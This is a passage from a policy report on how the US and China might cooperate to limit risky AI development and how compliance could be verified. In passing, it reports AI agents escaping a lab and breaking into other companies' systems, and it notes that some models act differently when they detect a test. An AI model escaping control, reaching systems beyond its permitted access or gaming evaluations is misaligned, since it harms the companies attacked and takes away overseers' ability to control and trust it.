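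The Cold War gives McGuire's argument mixed support. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles when the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the test ban. But the two countries did not cap their missile launchers until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. China was far behind both in nuclear weapons for decades, and it responded by building more and refusing to negotiate. A wide US lead in AI might therefore help with smaller measures such as a hotline but make China less willing to accept a cap.

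The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related point about Amodei, using the model by Roussel and colleagues. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, a greater fear of catastrophe would stop the follower from sprinting, but a shortage of chips would not. If so, showing Chinese scientists exactly how American agents escaped might do more good than another export rule. But McGuire could reply that a follower without chips cannot sprint very fast, regardless of how much it fears catastrophe.

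Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants leverage, but he would use it to get a mutual deal. He thinks China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI, then drop the threat in exchange for a shared slowdown. This gives China a better reason to agree than McGuire's proposal does. It also makes chips negotiable again, which McGuire wants to avoid, as do MacCarthy and Schonander.

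McGuire also warns against expecting too much from the Lima pledge. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent described human control of military decisions, which would prove McGuire wrong only if both governments put it in writing.

### From technical exchange to a speed limit

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, make the most modest proposal. Experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a few dangers, and would contact each other between meetings about urgent problems. The dangers would include cyberattacks, help with weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage power grids or other infrastructure.

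The two countries would not bargain, and neither would owe the other anything. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Lima pledge worked this way. Each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander would not seek shared norms, at least for now, and they think the agreed "red lines" that some analysts want are too ambitious for the next phase.

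An exchange like this could start quickly and would be hard to break, because neither side would promise anything. For the same reason, it could not stop a developer in either country from acting recklessly. Each side would also decide for itself how much useful information to share.

Kimmel wants a working group on one or two topics to start by sharing information and build up to real cooperation. His survey of seven former US officials and six Track II participants gives a rough idea of which topics to choose. Respondents gave each of the 12 topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make real progress) and one for value in reducing serious risks.

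When Kimmel combined the two scores, four topics came out ahead:

- threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that AI could make easier to build or use
- biosecurity controls on models
- terrorists and other non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Of these, only nuclear risk was also one of the two topics that the former officials gave a better than even chance of success. Kimmel still suggests that the two governments focus on AI-enabled weapons. He may be right, because a topic with even odds or worse can be worth trying if success would prevent an epidemic.

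The samples are too small to establish the order of the topics. If one of the seven officials had scored a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, perhaps enough to move that topic past the halfway mark. All seven were American, and nobody has published the same ratings from Chinese officials.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei would go beyond talks, starting with narrow agreements to ban AI help with biological weapons and to test powerful models before release. A harder step would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement that both countries accept. He has already designed one for American companies, which would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60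 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that models might reach a critical level of ability after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

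A speed limit could also favour one country, depending on how negotiators word it. Anthropic's version applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If an international agreement used the same wording, a Chinese developer several months behind the leaders would never have to wait, and China would catch up. Beijing might like that rule, but Washington would insist that the wait apply in both countries to any model that reached a fixed level of ability.

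Amodei compares his speed limit to the American–Soviet agreements that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering everyday questions.

### Common standards, a halt or sabotage

Trager does not expect the two countries to soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He wants an international body to write safety standards that governments would put into their own laws. The standards might ban deploying models that pose serious biological risks, or require outside safety evaluations. They might also allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.

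His model is the Financial Action Task Force, or FATF, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF checks whether each country has adequate laws and regulators, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries because they risk huge fines and losing access to dollars.

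Members of Trager's body could refuse to sell chips, cloud computing or their best models to countries that did not meet the standards. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold its chip-printing machines, and South Korea its memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months. They could read American law to check whether it required companies to report incidents, without sending inspectors, but it would be harder to tell whether companies were obeying it.

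The FATF has been less strict with powerful countries. In 2016 it found that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying who really owns a company, but never put the country on the grey list. Members of an AI body would be equally reluctant to punish the United States, which designs most of their chips. They might find it easier to act against China, and Beijing would notice the unequal treatment.

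Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further, calling for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until superintelligence can be developed safely. People would keep using today's safe systems in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first. As thezvi points out, this fear seems to be about a pause that China does not join, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody. Kimmel thinks that Beijing may see proposals for a pause as a hidden way to contain China, and that it is reluctant to offer the openness an agreement would need.

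Deterrence would not require an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a country bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could cut off its power or bomb its data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought the threat could stop either the US or China from trying.

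Deterrence avoids the problem of trusting China, but a threat works best when both sides know what will trigger it. A bid for AI dominance would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. It would probably look like a series of ordinary model releases and some very large data centres, and a nervous government could act too early. Katzke and Futerman count the same incentive to attack as a reason to expect war, which could follow if the threatened country carried on.

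Deterrence would also increase the need for an incident channel. If an agent escaped from an American lab and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have good reason to think the sabotage had begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves wanted governments to say in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack, which is difficult without talking.

| Proposal | What governments would do | What they would give up |
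|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange | Compare ways to test for a few dangers | Some information about their methods |
| Kimmel's working group | Cooperate on one or two dangers | More information, and some freedom to act alone |
| McGuire's talks under pressure | Discuss safety while the US tightens chip controls | The US loses chip sales and China loses access to chips |
| Amodei's speed limit | Make developers wait before a new model helps build the next | Up to two or three months per generation |
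| Trager's standards body | Adopt common safety rules and limit AI trade with countries that do not | Some control over their own rules, and some exports |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | Restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research | The chance to build superintelligence first |
| Deterrence | Threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance | Nothing on paper, but their own data centres become targets |

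The exchange and the working group are compatible with almost everything else in the table. The United States could start either one now while keeping its chip controls, and China could join without accepting second place. But of the proposals, these two would do the least to restrain a developer determined to go too fast. Amodei's speed limit is the mildest proposal that would slow anyone down, and no one has yet shown how to enforce it between two countries.

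### Two countries or many

Two governments can usually reach an agreement faster than 40 can, and the United States and China matter most. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). 80,000 Hours estimates a much wider gap between the United States and China. No third country is close to either of them in frontier models, so an agreement that left out Brazil or India would still cover nearly all the most dangerous AI development.

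A limit on compute would need to include countries besides the United States and China. Chinese companies train models in data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, and the machines and memory for making advanced chips come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those governments did not take part, a developer could move its work abroad or buy what it needed there.

Open-weight models create a different problem. Washington and Beijing could agree to test a model before a company published its weights, but afterwards anyone could remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the two countries work together to make the safeguards harder to remove. They warn against pressing China to stop publishing models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies and because Washington encourages open models at home.

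Many poorer countries also depend on cheap open-weight models. If two rich rivals agreed in private to stop publishing the best ones, those countries would lose access without having had a say. Palacio (2026) argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that rules will be legitimate only if developing economies and "middle powers" help write them. Including them is partly a matter of fairness, but it is also practical, since a government that had no part in writing a rule has little reason to enforce it.

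Middle powers could also put pressure on the US and China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU to let AI companies into their markets only if the companies accept outside audits and testing before release, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). American and Chinese companies would have to follow the same rules, even if their governments never agreed on any. The threat would work only if the countries acted together, because each would be tempted to let in a model that its competitors had refused.

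Larger groups have struggled to agree on their purpose. In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested an agency for superintelligence like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Less than a year later, Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the people involved were too varied. According to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, China has since created the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, which concentrates on helping developing countries use AI. Trump opposes any global regulation.

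Academic work has not settled which design is best. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared agreements to stop the spread of dangerous AI, agreements that rely on verification, and an international monopoly on the technology. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could weaken national sovereignty. They concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible.

The two routes are compatible, though some measures suit one better than the other. Only Washington and Beijing need to agree on how to warn each other about an escaped agent, and waiting for other countries would only delay a working channel. Singer's opposite example is security at biological laboratories, which has to improve everywhere because a terrorist can choose the weakest one. He thinks the two countries should lay the foundation for that effort, and MacCarthy and Schonander would also let their exchange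 grow to include others. The international network of AI safety institutes, set up in 2024, would be an obvious place to combine the two routes, but its founders left China out.

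## Whether either side could check that the other complies

How hard it would be to check compliance depends on what the United States and China promise. If they agreed only to compare testing methods, each could see for itself whether the other had shared anything useful. A limit on AI development would need much more checking, because a government that kept to it would lose ground if its rival cheated.

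*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates how well countries could verify several kinds of agreement. It judges that they could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but five years of serious effort could change that. Agreements on AI in weapons were rated the hardest to verify, with very limited prospects in 2025 and limited ones after five years. The Shenzhen understanding about human control of military decisions would therefore be among the hardest promises to check, even if the two governments wrote it down.

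### What each promise would require someone to see

If a government promises to report incidents but stays silent about one, the other side has to learn of it some other way and then show that officials knew. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim can complain, but there may be no outside evidence if engineers catch the agent inside the lab. A late report can also be innocent. For example, OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

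What companies must report also depends on how the law defines an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes an incident that a company would not have to report under the law's definition because it did no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to close the gap by saying that serious cyber breaches of a model or its infrastructure also count.

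To verify a promise to test models before use, someone has to confirm that the test took place, that the result was reported honestly and that the company is using the same model it tested. The last of these is fairly easy to check for open-weight models, because inspectors can compare the published weights with the tested copy. Chinese releases would often be easier to check than American ones because they are more often open-weight. But a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

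A cap on training runs limits the number of calculations used to train a model. That number depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long, so inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are running. Proposed caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

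A limit on recursive self-improvement is the hardest of the four to check. Inspectors would have to track what a company's models are doing and whether a new model had started developing its successor before a waiting period ended. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that American developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, with figures that auditors can check. Those reports would go to the US government, so the Chinese government would still need its own reasons to believe them.

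### Counting chips and finding data centres

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, and three companies make the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could record each new chip at these plants and follow it to a data centre. China also makes some of its own chips, so it would have to open its factories to inspectors too.

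Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

Satellite images can help find data centres. Epoch AI's researchers look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, according to its *Methodology*. They then estimate a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated that these could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

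Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The group relies mostly on public sources and has concentrated on the United States, so an intelligence agency looking at China would probably find more.

### How large a hidden site could be

A site with 100,000 current AI chips would be very hard to hide. Gigabyte's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a manufacturer's product page, says that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws up to 140 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment, the power adds up as follows:

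- **Servers:** 140 ÷ 72 is about 1.94 kilowatts a chip, or 194 MW for 100,000.
- **Other computing equipment:** an extra 14% brings the total to about 220 MW.
- **Cooling and other overheads:** another 20% to 40% brings it to between 265 and 310 MW.

A company filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives a slightly lower figure for the same chip, about 1.8 kilowatts. Future sites may need more power because Nvidia's newer Rubin chip reportedly uses 2.3 kilowatts by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

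The largest known AI data centre is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which has about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 100,000-chip site would need about a fifth as much and, at full power, would use about a third as much electricity as the city of San Diego. Epoch AI has already found and measured a Chinese site of similar size, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 112,000 chips and 170 MW, according to *AI data centers updates*.

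Satellite images are unreliable for finding data centres below about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. Ten megawatts can power about 4,500 GB300 chips, which together have the computing power of roughly 11,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, the unit researchers use to compare sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively tried to conceal it, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The site in the example would have about 250,000.

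Whether a hidden site matters depends on the cap. The times below assume that the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 1.5 days | 4 years |
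| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like a hospital's | 15 days | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 5 months | 400 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ is much easier to check than a cap of 10²⁴, though it also permits much more powerful models. To break the higher cap, a cheat would need a site that satellites have a good chance of finding, while a site that looks like an ordinary office could break the lower one in about two weeks.

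### Looking inside a declared data centre

Once a country has declared a data centre, inspectors can count the chips. Stationing officials at a private business has precedent, since the United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. But inspectors cannot tell what chips are running by looking at them.

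Instruments might reveal it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three kinds:

- **Features built into the chips** could record what they run. Some leading chips already have useful security features, but new ones would take years to spread, and Chinese officials would have to trust an American design or the reverse.
- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner had declared.
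- **Sensors** would measure things like power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.

Harack and colleagues think that separate devices, such as taps, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. These devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so both countries could examine them closely or make them together.

Most of the technology for checking compliance is still in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust.

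Programs that distinguish AI training from other computing work have done well when cloud companies cooperate. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically tested them against a hardware owner trying to fool them, the case that matters most between rivals.

If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could ask the owner to switch them off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require this, and would continuously check that the chips stayed off. A shutdown would be easy to verify but very expensive, since the same chips may be serving millions of customers.

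### What staff could report

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them now. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter a great deal to someone in China.

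Relying on insiders to report violations works much better against a large project than a small one. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others, a secret project with 500 staff would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year. With 20 staff, the chance would be 18%. The real chances could be far lower, because a government would choose loyal people and could frighten all of them at once.

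Recursive self-improvement would make compliance harder to check. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people need to know what a project is doing. Scher notes that inspectors could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people, but that only helps if they know where the systems are running.

### Two Cold War treaties

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets countries keep dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful work, and it provides for no inspections. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

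In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. The best evidence of a much larger biological weapons programme came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

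Inspection worked much better under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors also monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk from outside, around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray large containers to tell permitted missiles from banned ones without seeing the full design.

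The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

AI chips, like missiles, are physical objects that come from a few factories, which helps with verification. But the treaty banned the missiles outright, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. Finding an AI chip would not, because it can be used for permitted or prohibited work, just as the equipment in a Soviet laboratory could make either a vaccine or a weapon. Verifying a cap on training therefore requires counting the chips and knowing something about how they are being used.

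### Better algorithms and small experiments

Any compute cap gets looser as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed falls to a third each year, which is close to what researchers at Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. A model that took 10²⁷ operations would take about 10²⁶ after two years and 10²⁴ after a little over six. To keep blocking the same abilities, governments would have to lower the cap until it covered training runs too small for satellites to find. They would have to do so sooner if AI sped up research on algorithms.

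One reply is to start tracking chips early. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking still works when the cap falls, because inspectors follow each chip. If every new chip goes to a known data centre, inspectors only have to find the chips a country hid before the agreement began, and those would gradually become outdated.

Another reply is to restrict the research itself, but much of it leaves almost no trace. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

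However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Scher proposes inspecting the code used in large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which could expose secret research when a developer tried to use it. That would not help if the developer also had a large hidden cluster.

In a more sceptical paper, Koonin treats verification as a structural obstacle to limiting AI development, because researchers publish their knowledge and anyone can buy computing power. The point about knowledge is strong, but the one about computing power is weaker for frontier AI because so few companies can make the chips.

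### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspector who can read a company's code could also pass it to a competitor. The risk is greater if the data centre does military work, and neither government is likely to let its rival's officials look around freely. Harack and colleagues suggest building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, and they propose a way to check the computing without showing it to anyone:

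1. Equipment in the data centre turns the code, data and models into short digital fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the originals.
2. The company later sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints.
4. The computers run tests, including secret ones supplied by the other country, and release only the results.

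A neutral data centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets in both countries, so their intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to break into it. Harack and colleagues say securing it against very skilled hackers still needs research.

Companies might also insist on a delay before they hand anything over, so that their secrets lose some of their value first. But a long delay gives a cheating country more time. If the honest country had only a three-month lead, a check that came a year late might not prove the violation until that lead was gone.

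The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and to use the talks with China to prepare for verification. An American company could test the verification equipment in its own data centre, and hire a team to try to fool it, before either government signed an agreement.
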